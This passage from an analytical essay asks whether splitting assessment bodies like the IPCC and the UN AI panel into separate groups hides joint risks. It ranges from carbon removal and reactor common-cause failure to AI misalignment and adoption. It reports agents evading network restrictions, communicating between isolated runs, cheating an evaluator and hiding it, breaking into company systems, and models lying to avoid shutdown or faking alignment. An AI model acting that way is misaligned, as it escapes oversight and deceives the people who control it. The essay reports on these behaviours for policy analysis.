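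### What the joint special reports added

The IPCC assigned that job in its next assessment cycle, when all three working groups contributed to special reports on 1.5°C of warming (2018) and on climate change and land (2019). In the first report, every pathway that kept warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot used some method of removing carbon dioxide, for a total of 100 to 1,000 billion tonnes over the century. The upper figure is about 24 years of emissions at the then-current rate.

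The report then compared the carbon removal that the pathways required with other research on how much was possible. In some pathways, BECCS removed up to 8 billion tonnes a year by mid-century, but the report's review of recent literature put its potential at no more than 5 billion. The summary for governments stated plainly that the upper end of the pathways exceeded this potential.

They also set out four pathways. One needed no BECCS because people used much less energy, and its energy crops covered 0.2 million square kilometres in 2050. Another used BECCS to remove nearly 1,200 billion tonnes over the century, with crops on 7.2 million square kilometres, almost the area of Australia. Ministers could now see that the amount of removal depended partly on how societies chose to live.

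The report on land warned that using energy crops or new forests to remove several billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year could greatly increase the demand for converting land, which could harm food security. It also found that the same area of energy crops would pose less risk in a world with slow population growth and well-regulated land use than in one with rapid growth and weak regulation.

These reports are good evidence that joint work can expose a hidden assumption, because the crucial step was to compare one field's demand for land and carbon storage with another field's estimate of the supply. They are weaker evidence that separate groups could not have done the same, because by 2018 there was also new research on land, a public controversy, and a request from governments for a report on 1.5°C. Any of these might have led a mitigation group working alone to examine the assumption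 more closely.

In September 2023, about 170 policymakers, practitioners and IPCC authors met in London to discuss how to make the next assessment more useful. *AR7 Idea Generation Workshop* (De Meyer, Steller and colleagues, 2024) lists the potential and limits of carbon removal among the subjects on which participants wanted systematic reviews, because the existing evidence was still fragmented across disciplines. The organisers also interviewed people who had written the sixth assessment. One recalled that there was plenty of literature on how mitigation projects fared in practice, but that nobody had explicitly told the team to assess it. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that evidence can be missed because authors tend to assess what the outline asks for, which merging the groups would not change.

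### Mitigation scenarios without climate damage

Most mitigation scenarios describe an economy unharmed by climate change. In these scenarios, incomes grow as they would in a stable climate whether warming reaches 4°C or 1.5°C, except that the 1.5°C scenarios include the cost of cutting emissions.

Suppose, for illustration, that world output in 2050 would be 200 units without climate damage or climate policy, and that a strict policy costs 4 units. In a model that omits climate damage, the policy lowers output to 196, making the world 2% poorer. Now suppose that unchecked warming would destroy 12 units and that the policy would reduce this loss to 4. Output would be 188 without the policy and 192 with it, after subtracting the policy's cost and the remaining damage, so the policy would make the world about 2% richer.

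Modellers had a sound reason for leaving climate damage out of the SSPs. The SSPs describe societies "in the absence of climate change or climate policies" so that researchers can use them as a common starting point. An impact researcher takes an SSP, adds warming and measures the difference. If the SSP already included lost harvests, the researcher would count them twice. Leaving damage out becomes a problem when someone uses the same scenario to judge whether mitigation is worth its cost.

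Schultes, Piontek and colleagues (2021), in *Economic damages from on-going climate change imply deeper near-term emission cuts*, added statistical estimates of how warming affects economic growth to an integrated assessment model constrained by the 2°C limit. With this damage included, the best course was to cut emissions sooner. The gap between countries' pledges for 2030 and the best level of emissions in that year was two-thirds larger than in a model with only the limit. The size of the effect depended heavily on how long economic damage persists, which the researchers described as highly uncertain.

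Climate damage could also alter the scenarios in ways unrelated to cost. Heat and drought may reduce the yield of the energy crops that carbon removal depends on, so a model that omits climate impacts may overstate how much carbon those crops can remove.

In 2022 the mitigation group estimated that limiting warming to 2°C would leave world output in 2050 between 1.3% and 2.7% lower than under current policies, and stated that this excluded climate damage and the cost of adaptation. It had also worked with the impacts group on comparing the costs of mitigation with the harm it avoids. The mitigation group reported in its summary that, in most of the studies assessed, the economic benefits of limiting warming to 2°C exceeded the costs. A government that read only the cost estimate would have formed a very different impression from one that read both findings.

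The two groups had not managed such a comparison in the fifth assessment. In its review, the IPCC explained that they could not match the costs of mitigation at each level of warming with the harm avoided, because there were too few good estimates of damage and some of the harm was hard to measure in money. A shared vocabulary like the IPCC's for uncertainty could not have solved this, because converting the loss of a coral reef into a percentage of output requires a contested judgment about the reef's value.

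Adding climate damage to the scenarios clearly changes the results, but the other conditions for blaming the division between groups are largely unmet. The impacts group had no reliable estimate to pass on, and the mitigation authors knew what their scenarios lacked. Modellers deliberately left damage out, and the omission persisted because research on damage was weak. Participants in the IPCC's review doubted that the existing groups were the best structure for linking adaptation with mitigation, but they offered no evidence that a different structure would have produced the missing estimates.

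However, weaknesses in the research cannot be entirely separated from the IPCC's own organisation. Slade and colleagues cite Béatrice Cointe's argument that the need to organise scenarios for the IPCC has largely shaped the work and structure of the community that builds integrated assessment models. If she is right, the IPCC influences which scenarios exist for it to assess. If the impacts and mitigation groups had jointly asked for scenarios that included damage, modellers might have produced them sooner.

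## When separate estimates miss a joint risk

Even if two groups each estimate their part of a risk correctly, a reader who combines their figures can get the whole risk wrong. Suppose engineers estimate how likely AI agents are to be misaligned, and economists estimate how much critical work, such as running power grids or hospital rotas, firms will give to agents. A government wants to know how much critical work misaligned agents will do. Multiplying the two estimates gives the right answer only if the two quantities don't tend to rise and fall together.

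### What multiplying averages leaves out

Let M be the chance that agents are misaligned, and D the share of critical work that firms give to them. Both depend on how the next few years go, so each has a range of possible values. E[M], the expected value of M, is its average over all the possible futures, with each future weighted by its probability. E[D] is the same average for D. In any one future, M multiplied by D is the share of critical work that a government should expect misaligned agents to do. The average of that share over all futures is:

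E[MD] = E[M]E[D] + Cov(M, D)

The last term is the covariance of M and D, which measures how far they move together. In each future, M and D each differ from their averages by some amount, positive or negative, and the covariance is the average of the product of these two differences. It is positive if M tends to be high when D is high, and negative if M tends to be high when D is low. If groups report only the averages, E[M] and E[D], readers cannot calculate the covariance from them.

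In this invented example, competition between firms may be strong or weak. If it is strong, developers test their agents less before release, and customers adopt them faster to keep up with rivals.

| | Strong competition (probability 0.3) | Weak competition (probability 0.7) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, chance of misalignment | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| D, share of critical work | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.38 |
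| M × D | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.067 |

A government that receives only the two averages will multiply 0.11 by 0.38, get 0.042, and expect misaligned agents to do 42 of every 1,000 critical tasks. The right figure is 67, about 60% higher. The difference, 25 per 1,000 or 0.025, is the covariance of M and D. Under strong competition, M is 0.14 above its average and D is 0.42 above its average. Under weak competition, M is 0.06 below and D is 0.18 below. The products of these pairs are 0.059 and 0.011, and their weighted average is 0.025.

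Both groups' averages are correct. The error arises because each group averages over strong and weak competition before passing on its result. The averages also don't show that about nine-tenths of the risk comes from the less likely future.

The error can be larger if harm grows faster than the share of work. If agents fail while running one of a city's ten hospitals, the other nine can take its patients, but if they fail while running all ten, no hospital can. If harm grows with the square of D, using the averages gives 0.11 × 0.38², or 0.016, while the true value is 0.049, about three times higher. The economists could correct part of this error alone by reporting the average of D², which is 0.22, instead of leaving readers to square the average of D. That would raise the estimate to 0.024. The rest of the error comes from the link between M and D, so correcting it takes information from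 both groups.

Swapping the two values of D gives a case in which firms hold back when misalignment is more likely. They give agents 0.2 of their critical work in the future where M is 0.25, and 0.8 in the future where M is 0.05. The average of D rises to 0.62, and the product of the averages is 0.068. The true value is lower, at 0.043, because the covariance is now negative. A government that multiplied the averages would overestimate the risk by more than half, and might pay for controls that the firms' caution had made less necessary.

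Separate estimates can therefore overstate a risk as well as understate it, and for AI it is uncertain which they do. Competition could increase both misalignment and adoption. But the UN's scientific panel listed uncertainty about risks among the things that slow adoption, which suggests that firms may adopt agents more slowly when they have reason to distrust them.

The groups could reduce the error without merging. If each reported how widely its estimate varied, a reader could at least bound the missing term, because the size of a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations (how far each quantity typically lies from its average). In the first example, this puts the joint value between about 0.017 and 0.067. If one of the two quantities were almost certain, the range would be very narrow and multiplying the estimates would be safe.

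A better remedy is for both groups to report their results for the same scenarios. A reader who has M and D for both strong and weak competition can fill in the bottom row of the table. Even without knowing how probable each scenario is, the reader would see that the joint risk is twenty times higher in one than in the other. The finance minister who tried to combine the IPCC's findings in 2007 lacked such a common starting point.

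The division into groups is to blame if the engineers and economists had each worked out how their estimates varied with competition and then published only averages, but not if neither had studied competition.

### Common-cause failure in nuclear reactors

Reactor safety engineers have long had to deal with the same mistake. A nuclear power station keeps several diesel generators to power its safety systems if the grid fails. Suppose each of three generators fails to start one time in a hundred, and any one of them is enough. If their failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. But the generators may come from the same manufacturer, and the same crew may maintain them using the same faulty instructions. Engineers call the loss of several parts through one shared cause a common-cause failure.

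Something similar happened to the shutdown system at Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. On 22 February 1983, the reactor failed to shut down automatically because two breakers stayed closed when they should have opened. Both failed again three days later. Operators shut the reactor down by hand each time. *Issue 75*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) summary of the case, attributes the failures to excessive wear caused by improper maintenance of the relays that open the breakers. An analyst who multiplied the two breakers' failure rates would have treated them as independent safeguards, although poor maintenance had worn out both. The NRC had already warned plant operators about closely related problems in two bulletins and a circular.

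The beta-factor model, which dates from 1975, is a simple way to allow for shared causes. Beta (β) is the fraction of a part's failures that come from a cause that disables the whole group at once. If q is the probability that one generator fails, the probability of losing all three is roughly:

[(1 − β) × q]³ + β × q

The first term is the chance that all three fail for separate reasons, and the second is the chance that a shared cause disables them together. In a 1988 guide, the NRC suggested a β of 0.1, or some other cautious value, for an initial check of which shared failures matter. With β at 0.1 and q at 0.01, the first term is less than one in a million but the second is one in a thousand, so the total risk is about a thousand times higher than the figure from simple multiplication. Adding a fourth generator would cut the multiplied figure to one in a hundred million but would hardly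 change the beta-factor result.

A mistaken assumption of independence can also remove a risk from the analysis. A large plant has so many possible combinations of failures that analysts usually have to discard those with very low probabilities. The NRC warned that analysts often discard simultaneous failures of several parts because multiplying the separate probabilities gives such a small number, whereas adding a term for a shared cause would have kept them in. An AI assessment could lose a risk in the same way if assessors judged from separate averages that the risk was too unlikely to deserve a section.

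The beta-factor model is meant for shared causes that engineers cannot identify or cannot practically model in detail. The NRC advised engineers to include known links in the analysis directly. In June 1977, three of the four diesel generators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania became unavailable at the same time. To correct an earlier fault, staff had connected the compressed-air systems that start two of the generators to the system of a third. When they later took the third generator out of service for maintenance, the other two lost their air supply. An analyst who knew of the connection could have modeled it exactly instead of using an estimated fraction.

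Estimates of β are uncertain. Shared failures are rare, so engineers have to pool records from many plants with different designs. When several teams analysed the same problem in one exercise, differences in how they interpreted the data were the largest source of variation in their results. Some plant records also omitted many single-part failures, which would make shared failures look like a larger fraction of the total than they were. A later report for the NRC cautioned that uncertainties in the method could sometimes lead analysts to overestimate the potential for common-cause failure.

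In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) apply the same reasoning to methods of making AI systems safe. If ten methods each have a one in ten chance of failing, and a catastrophe requires all ten to fail, the risk is one in ten billion when the failures are independent, but one in ten when the methods all fail under the same conditions. Dung and Mai checked seven methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three relatively cheap methods, which train a system on ratings from people, ratings from another AI system or guidance from a weaker supervisor, were all vulnerable to the same five conditions. These included a system learning early in training to pretend to be aligned, and work being about as hard to check as to do.

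One of Dung and Mai's seven conditions is social. A method may fail because developers are unwilling to accept its "safety tax", the money or performance they give up to make a system safe. Dung and Mai judged that two approaches with a higher safety tax would avoid most of the weaknesses that the low-tax methods share. One would build systems that explain and predict but do not pursue goals, and the other relies on people to break difficult tasks into simpler ones. But companies that fear falling behind their rivals are unlikely to adopt either. If this is right, engineers cannot estimate M from the quality of the available methods alone. They also need to know which methods companies will use, and that depends on commercial pressure, which also affects D.

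This is only a reason to expect a shared cause, because Dung and Mai reached their conclusions by argument rather than by measurement. They examined only a sample of methods and describe their analysis as highly uncertain. The reactor cases also show that engineers from a single profession can wrongly treat the parts of one machine as independent. A merged group of AI experts could make the same mistake unless somebody looked for shared causes.

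### Simon's account of nearly decomposable systems

If every subject depended strongly on every other, nobody could study any of them separately. The American social scientist Herbert Simon set out conditions under which separate study works. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called a system nearly decomposable if the connections within each part are strong while those between parts are weak but not negligible. Such a system has two properties:

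- In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others.
- In the long run, each part depends on the others only in an aggregate way, so a summary of what they are doing is enough.

Simon's example was a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Inside, thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ widely. After several days the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Once temperatures within each room have evened out, an observer needs only one thermometer per room to track later changes.

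Simon expressed this mathematically as a grid of numbers, each giving the rate at which heat flows between two cubicles. If the cubicles are listed room by room, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is below some small limit. Lowering the limit makes it more accurate to treat the rooms separately, but fewer systems meet it.

In an AI assessment, the working groups would correspond to rooms. Engineers can safely study how agents fail while economists study how firms adopt them if the two subjects have little effect on each other during the period assessed, or if the groups can summarise those effects in a few figures and exchange them. In the invented example, the subjects affect each other a lot, and a single average for each is too crude a summary. Two figures, one for strong competition and one for weak, would be enough.

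Simon thought most social systems were nearly decomposable, especially formal organisations, where boundaries between departments act like walls between rooms. But he called this a "rather strong property" and, in economics, had to make an exception for household consumption. Economists can study many industries separately because the price of a commodity depends mainly on a few other prices and on general measures such as the average price level, but household consumption has strong links to most industries. Competition between AI companies might be a similar exception, because it can affect how thoroughly developers test agents, how fast customers adopt them and how much both spend on oversight.

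It also matters that the building's outer walls are perfectly insulated. If they let heat in, a heatwave would warm all the rooms at once, and their temperatures would rise together even though almost no heat passed between them. Misalignment and adoption could likewise rise together even if neither affected the other. Weak links between two subjects therefore don't make separate estimates safe unless the groups also account for outside causes that act on both.

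The blog post *Simon on complexity* (2013) calls Simon's view of social complexity "significantly incomplete" because he never adopted the theory of complex adaptive systems, whose members change their behaviour in response to one another. This criticism is relevant to AI companies, which watch their rivals, and customers, who learn from one another's accidents. A link that was weak during one assessment may be strong by the next, so a body that once had good reason to divide its work would need to check whether that reason still holds.

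Simon also suggested that people may notice mainly the systems that divide neatly, because others may be too complicated for them to understand. Experts can easily sort AI into capabilities, impacts and ethics, but for the same reason, this is only weak evidence that the subject itself divides that way.

### Evidence that would settle the question for AI

Researchers could investigate whether AI's technical and social parts are nearly decomposable, starting with how quickly each reacts to changes in the other. For example, they could measure how soon customers withdraw critical work from an agent after its developer discloses that it has seriously disobeyed instructions, or how soon developers shorten their safety tests after a rival cuts its prices. If such reactions take several years, a group that reports annually can treat the other group's subject as fixed, but if they take weeks, each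 group's assumptions about the other's subject may be out of date before governments read them.

An assessment body could also test whether its groups exchange enough detail. It could give economists a single average rate at which agents break instructions, ask for a forecast, and then ask for another after giving them separate rates for different kinds of work and levels of competition. If the two forecasts are close, the average was an adequate summary. If they differ greatly, the groups need to exchange more detail. The test would take little work, but it requires known rates, and counts of incidents that users post online do not provide them.

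To estimate the covariance, researchers would need to observe misalignment and adoption together, for example by recording how often agents break instructions at particular firms and how much critical work those firms give them. Comparing firms at one moment could be misleading, because careful firms may have fewer misaligned agents and also give agents less work, or firms with unreliable agents may use them less. Researchers couldn't tell from either pattern what would happen when competition increases everywhere at once. They would have to compare periods or industries with different amounts of competition, and perhaps also run experiments that vary the pressure on agents directly.

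A simpler check, which needs no new data, is for each group to list the conditions it held fixed in its estimates, such as the strength of competition, the price of computing or the amount that firms spend on checking agents' work. Any condition on both lists could be a shared cause, and the groups could report their results for the same high and low values of it. Comparing the lists would show where multiplying the groups' averages is unsafe, though it would not prove that a shared condition has a large effect.

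Whether separate estimates miss a joint risk will probably depend on the subject. The harm a disobedient agent does in a hospital depends a great deal on whether the hospital keeps staff who can draw up a rota by hand, while the electricity a data centre uses to train a model hardly depends on this. If most links are weak and a few are strong, an assessment body can keep its separate groups for most of the work and have them estimate the strongly linked quantities together, much as Simon gave household consumption special treatment while still studying industries separately.

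## How current AI assessments divide the work

If a few links between subjects are strong, an assessment body needs a way for specialists in one subject to notice when their conclusions depend on another. The UN's AI panel designed its procedures partly for this purpose. Its July 2026 report still treats economic growth and loss of control almost entirely separately, although there is little evidence that the division into working groups caused this.

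### Forty members in seven groups

The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, from more than 2,600 applicants. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two share a nationality. The panel first met on 3 March and elected two co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. It published its preliminary report on 1 July.

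The panel split the work among seven working groups, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* has a section for each subject:

1. AI science, advances and trajectories
2. Societal applications in science, health, education and agriculture
3. Economic implications
4. Security, systems and environmental implications
5. Human rights, information and democracy
6. Cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
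7. Management, governance and reliability

This division is finer than capabilities, impacts and ethics, but it follows similar lines. The third group covers growth and jobs. Loss of control falls mainly to the fourth group, which also covers cyberattacks and electronic waste.

Bengio described the panel's procedures to the General Assembly on 19 June, in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Members ranked the working groups and chose where they could contribute most. To keep the groups from working in isolation, they agreed unanimously that everyone could read the other groups' drafts, attend their meetings and follow their decisions. A volunteer in each group kept the work on schedule and raised problems at a weekly meeting of the whole panel. After meeting in Madrid in April, the members added an editorial group with at least one volunteer from each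 working group. It met weekly to make urgent decisions, help the groups communicate and take on neglected tasks, and any member could attend. Most members had two or three meetings a week.

Seven groups form 21 pairs, compared with three pairs among the IPCC's three groups, so there are more pairs that may need to share findings. But sharing between any two groups is easier. If each member joined only one group, the groups would average fewer than six people, and an economist who wanted to know how often agents disobey could ask a few colleagues the same week. An IPCC author would have to find the right person among hundreds, and that person might be working to a different deadline.

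However, access to a draft does not oblige anyone to use it. Bengio said the volunteers handled schedules, communication and unfinished tasks. He did not mention anyone whose job was to check whether one group's findings, such as the evidence that agents break instructions, changed another group's numbers. He also had reasons to present the arrangements favourably, because he was reporting on his own panel to the governments that had created it and asking them to fund further meetings.

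### Growth and loss of control in the July report

One part of the panel's report sets out eight findings that cut across the groups, including one on agents, and the next part gives the findings for each domain. A link between economics and loss of control could have appeared in either part.

The economics section covers jobs as well as growth. In the full-automation scenario, output rises tenfold, but real wages fall sharply and labour's share of income drops from about 60% towards zero once machines do more than about 80% of tasks. The panel also cites early evidence that employment has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish studies have found almost no effect on hours, wages or hiring.

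The panel does not mention agents in this section. It explains that the gains depend on skills, data, the reorganisation of firms and bottlenecks in production, but does not consider how growth or jobs would change if the systems doing the work ignored instructions. Agents that ignored instructions might reduce growth but protect some jobs, because firms would need people to check the agents' work. The panel comes closest to the subject in a list of topics for further study, where it asks how liability and safety rules will adapt to models that change weekly and are hard to scrutinise.

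Loss of control appears in several other parts of the report. In the finding on how fast capabilities are advancing, the panel links it to deception and cites models that lied and cheated to avoid being shut down. In the finding on agents, the panel warns that the risk grows significantly as systems get more freedom to act, and that current oversight does not adequately cover systems that pretend to be aligned or recognise when someone is testing them. The panel describes keeping agents controllable as an unsolved problem in the security section. It writes in the governance section that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems remain underdeveloped, and gives a similar warning in the executive summary.

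These warnings are hard to combine with the forecasts because the sections do not share a scenario. In the science section, the panel describes three undated stages: a short-term future in which early agents handle real tasks, a medium-term one with networks of agents, and a long-term one in which agents improve themselves and AI is deeply embedded in the economy. The economic forecasts give dates, such as 2030, or cover ten years, but they rest on their own scenarios. Readers cannot tell from the report whether the tenfold rise in output would occur in the medium-term or the long-term future, so they cannot judge how controllable the agents behind it would be.

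Sharing a scenario for capabilities would help only partly. The panel cites a large survey in which economists, AI researchers and others forecast productivity under different scenarios for AI's progress. Most of their disagreement was within each scenario, because they differed about how labour markets would absorb AI. Whether firms can trust an agent to work unsupervised is likely to affect how quickly that happens, so a useful joint scenario would need to specify how reliable and controllable agents are as well as what they can do.

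The panel's medium-term future also nearly assumes a risk away. It includes mature tools for understanding the inside of AI models and established governance frameworks. Elsewhere in the report, the panel describes both as far from ready, and it does not explain how they would mature in time. The panel calls its futures possible trajectories rather than predictions, but a government that plans around this one would be counting on oversight that does not yet exist.

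The panel discusses competition between AI companies, which could affect both misalignment and adoption, in two separate sections. In the economics section, it describes markets for the largest models as tending towards oligopoly, which lets a few firms charge high prices. In the security section, it warns that pure competition between companies and countries could cause a race to the bottom on safety. Both can be true, since a few large firms can compete fiercely. But the panel does not consider whether concentration makes the race better or worse, although this matters for estimating how misalignment and adoption are correlated.

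The panel ends with a list of seven areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including productivity, jobs, chemical and biological misuse, the environment and the effectiveness of governance instruments. Loss of control is not on the list, although the panel says that keeping agents controllable is an unsolved problem and that the risks from interacting agents are poorly understood. The omission is weak evidence that dividing the work hides alignment risks, because the panel introduces the list as examples and at least two of the entries fall under the fourth group's subjects.

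### Passages that join the subjects

Other parts of the report connect the groups' subjects. In the science section, the panel calls agents "a new digital workforce", then adds that they bring significant concerns, including security vulnerabilities. In the finding on agents, it calls for closer work with operators of critical infrastructure, and for rules on liability and incident reporting that work even when nobody is clearly in charge of an agent. It also links developers' use of AI to write code to a higher likelihood of losing control, because faster progress may produce systems that outsmart people. In the security section, it finds that alignment failures and security vulnerabilities make each other worse. It also treats sycophancy as both a technical failure and a danger to users' mental health.

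The groups could combine technical evidence with evidence about society. The economic forecasts are the clearest exception, which suggests that a particular link was missing, rather than that the whole structure kept subjects apart.

Salvaggio (2026) identifies a different inconsistency in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. He praises the statement in the human rights section that harm comes mainly from decisions about design and deployment, but argues that much of the rest of the report undermines it because the panel defines AI without reference to the people who develop it. The definition does describe machines that perceive, learn and act, and it doesn't mention developers. But Salvaggio overstates how much of the report leaves developers out. The panel observes in its finding on the concentration of AI development that private firms make many of the decisions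 about training data, safeguards and release, and it attributes the effects described in its finding on persuasion to developers' choices.

### Haste, consensus and missing records

Several slips in the report suggest a lack of time. In the main text of the economics section, for example, the panel says the survey's median forecast is that AI will add about 1.2% a year to total factor productivity in the United States. Total factor productivity measures output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. In the footnote, the panel gives 1.2% as the growth of total factor productivity as a whole, which would include gains unrelated to AI. The economists were writing about their own subject, so this slip didn't come from misunderstanding another field.

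Other mistakes occurred when material moved between sections. The economics section states that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The executive summary changes this to "over 60%", replaces 1940 with 1945, and omits that the figure is for the United States. The governance section refers readers to section 2.2 for the evaluation of AI systems, but that section is about the concentration of AI development, and evaluation is in section 2.1. Because the mistakes occur both within and between subjects, haste explains them better than the division into groups does.

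The need for consensus may also have kept some links out of the report. Ressa told the General Assembly that agreement among 40 scientists pulls a report towards the centre, that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation, and that governments should read the report as the minimum of the panel's concern. Members who agreed that agents sometimes disobey may still have disagreed about whether this would matter to an economy. If so, the economists saw the evidence, and the panel as a whole chose not to address the question.

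Drafts and comments could show what happened, as they did for the IPCC's glacier error, but the panel's list of publications contains only the July report and a later brief. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) includes the panel's "structural opacity" among its objections to the panel's work. The economists had access to the other groups' drafts, so it would be hard to show that the evidence never reached them. Unless that can be shown, the division does not meet the test for having caused the omission.

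### The September brief

The panel returned to loss of control sooner than it had planned. In July 2026 it named the environment, child safety and governance instruments as likely subjects for thematic briefs, while leaving room for others. On 21 September it published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on an incident involving OpenAI's AI agents. Between May and July, with no human directing the individual steps, agents in the company's cybersecurity training and tests had got past network restrictions and communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate. They had also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broken into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

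In this brief, the panel combines subjects that it had treated more separately in July. According to Bengio's summary in the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it, and all three had come together in a real system. The environment depends on how a company runs its computers and tests, so someone who studies only the model cannot judge the risk. The panel also concluded that a local failure could spread between organisations and countries, and it reviewed safety practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity.

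The brief also covers civil liability and insurance, which are economic questions. The panel noted that making companies pay for unsafe activity raises difficulties about causation, reasonable care and losses too large for a single firm. But economists could not use the brief to correct a growth forecast. The incident took place in a developer's own training and tests, so it does not show how often agents disobey in ordinary offices or hospitals, and the panel did not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen.

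Tucker and colleagues object that the panel treated a corporate failure mainly as a technical one. In their view, the agents did what anyone should expect from a system with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules. They would give more weight to the liability of the companies that build and deploy such systems, and less to a contested risk of catastrophe. They also warn against treating an agent's written reasoning as evidence of human-like motives.

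The panel had acknowledged much of this. In its press release, it called neglected cybersecurity practices the immediate lesson, and the brief attributes agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training, testing and access. The two sides disagree mostly about emphasis, since an agent can be misaligned and a company careless at the same time. If companies that train agents hastily also contain them badly, the two dangers will rise together, and anyone who assesses them separately will underestimate the combined risk.

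The panel released the brief as an unedited version and promised to post later versions beside the earlier ones so readers can trace changes. It announced no change to its working groups and did not say which members or groups wrote the brief. The brief therefore shows that the panel can bring subjects together quickly when the question is narrow, but not how it organised people to do so. The panel's next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in May 2027. Bengio had told the General Assembly that the panel might also set up a way to consult outside experts, who could include people who know how firms use agents.

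### Other designs

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, has a single writing team instead of separate working groups. Experts nominated by governments advise the team, and outside reviewers comment on its drafts. For the 2026 edition, the reviewers included AI companies, research institutes and the labour economist David Autor. The report covers loss of control and labour-market effects in the same chapter, though under different headings. Its idea of passive loss of control, through growing reliance on AI, depends on facts about both technology and work. The team also publishes shorter updates between editions. In autumn 2025, it issued one on capabilities and what they imply for risk, and another on safeguards.

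A single team probably finds such connections more easily, but comparing the safety report with the UN panel's work does not isolate that effect. The safety report concentrates on risks and does not set out to assess AI's benefits, so its writers had less need to reconcile forecasts of growth with warnings about control. The UN panel also cited the safety report in its passages on alignment, and Bengio led both projects, so the panel is unlikely to have treated growth and loss of control separately because nobody knew of the connection.

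While governments were still negotiating the form of the UN panel, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested another structure in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. The Oxford plan would have had four working groups, which form six pairs instead of 21, and an expert committee with two advisory councils, one for industry and one for civil society. According to *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), the industry council would have included companies that deploy AI as well as those that develop it. Each working group could have had up to three experts with ties to industry.

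Companies that deploy agents are most likely to know how often agents disobey at work and how much the damage costs. A council of these companies might therefore have supplied evidence that the panel lacked in July. Reducing the boundaries between groups could not have supplied it. The companies would also have had an interest in playing down failures, which is a good reason to limit their number. Governments chose a different design, so nobody has tested either effect.

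An earlier, narrower proposal came in October 2023, when the technology executives Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt and several co-authors called for an International Panel on AI Safety, modelled on the IPCC. A body devoted to safety could avoid some internal divisions and study loss of control in more depth. But economists would then work for another body, with its own members and timetable. Safety and economics would still be divided, and experts in the two fields would be less likely to attend the same weekly meeting.

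The European Union divided the work differently again when it prepared its code of practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments companies can adopt to show that they comply with EU law. One working group covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered successive stages in handling severe risks: identifying and assessing them, reducing them by technical means, and reducing them through company governance. The final code of July 2025 combined the work of these three groups in a single chapter on safety and security.

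The drafters had a stronger reason to reconcile their work than people writing an assessment do. If one group had defined a severe risk differently from another, a company could not have followed both sets of commitments. An assessment can contain two incompatible assumptions for years before anyone has to act on them. However, the three groups all worked on safety, so combining their drafts was probably easier than combining safety with economics. The code is also a set of commitments, not a review of evidence, so it is only a partial guide for the UN panel.

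### How far the comparison with the IPCC holds

Like the IPCC, the UN panel divides its work by subject, reviews existing research, and aims to inform policy without prescribing it. These similarities matter most for hidden risks because they make both bodies depend on the scenarios researchers have published. If economists have not modelled a workforce of AI agents that disobey instructions, neither body's procedures can produce the missing results.

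| | IPCC | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|
| Main reports | Every five to seven years | Every year, with briefs in between |
| Authors | Hundreds of volunteer scientists | 40 appointed members |
| Working groups | Three, each with its own report | Seven, with one joint report |
| Government approval | Summaries approved line by line | None |

The UN panel and the IPCC are likely to fail in different ways. The UN panel's groups publish together, whereas the IPCC's publish months apart, so the timetable is less likely to make one UN group miss another's finding. A small panel that meets every week should also find it easier to agree on terms than hundreds of authors in three separate teams. But a group of six has less expertise to draw on than an IPCC author team covering the same range of subjects, so it may miss research that a larger group would know.

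AI also changes faster than the climate. In July the panel reported that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, had risen from 8% to 45% in sixteen months. At that pace, an annual report on capabilities can be out of date within months, and so can an economic forecast based on it. The IPCC's experience is therefore a poor guide to how often an AI panel should report, and the September brief may be a better model for risks that emerge between annual reports.

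Governments do not approve the panel's text, so it avoids the process in which they have reworded or removed parts of IPCC summaries. The UN does not review the panel's findings either. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the negotiations, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments wanted to limit the UN's role to administrative and logistical support, partly because UN agencies compete over mandates and funds. Governments did, however, appoint the panel's members and set its scope before it began writing, and Ressa told them that the panel had felt pressure from governments and from a field that depends heavily on industry funding.

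The General Assembly excluded military uses of AI from the panel's scope, and this is the most important limit on its work. The panel does not assess autonomous weapons or the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. The exclusion also affects the assessment of civilian risks, because armed forces and companies may use similar models, and military rivalry is one reason for the competition between countries that the panel warns could weaken safety. The panel can mention that competition but cannot examine its military side. Rearranging the working groups would not change this, because the restriction comes from the resolution that created the panel.

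## Misaligned agents in economic use

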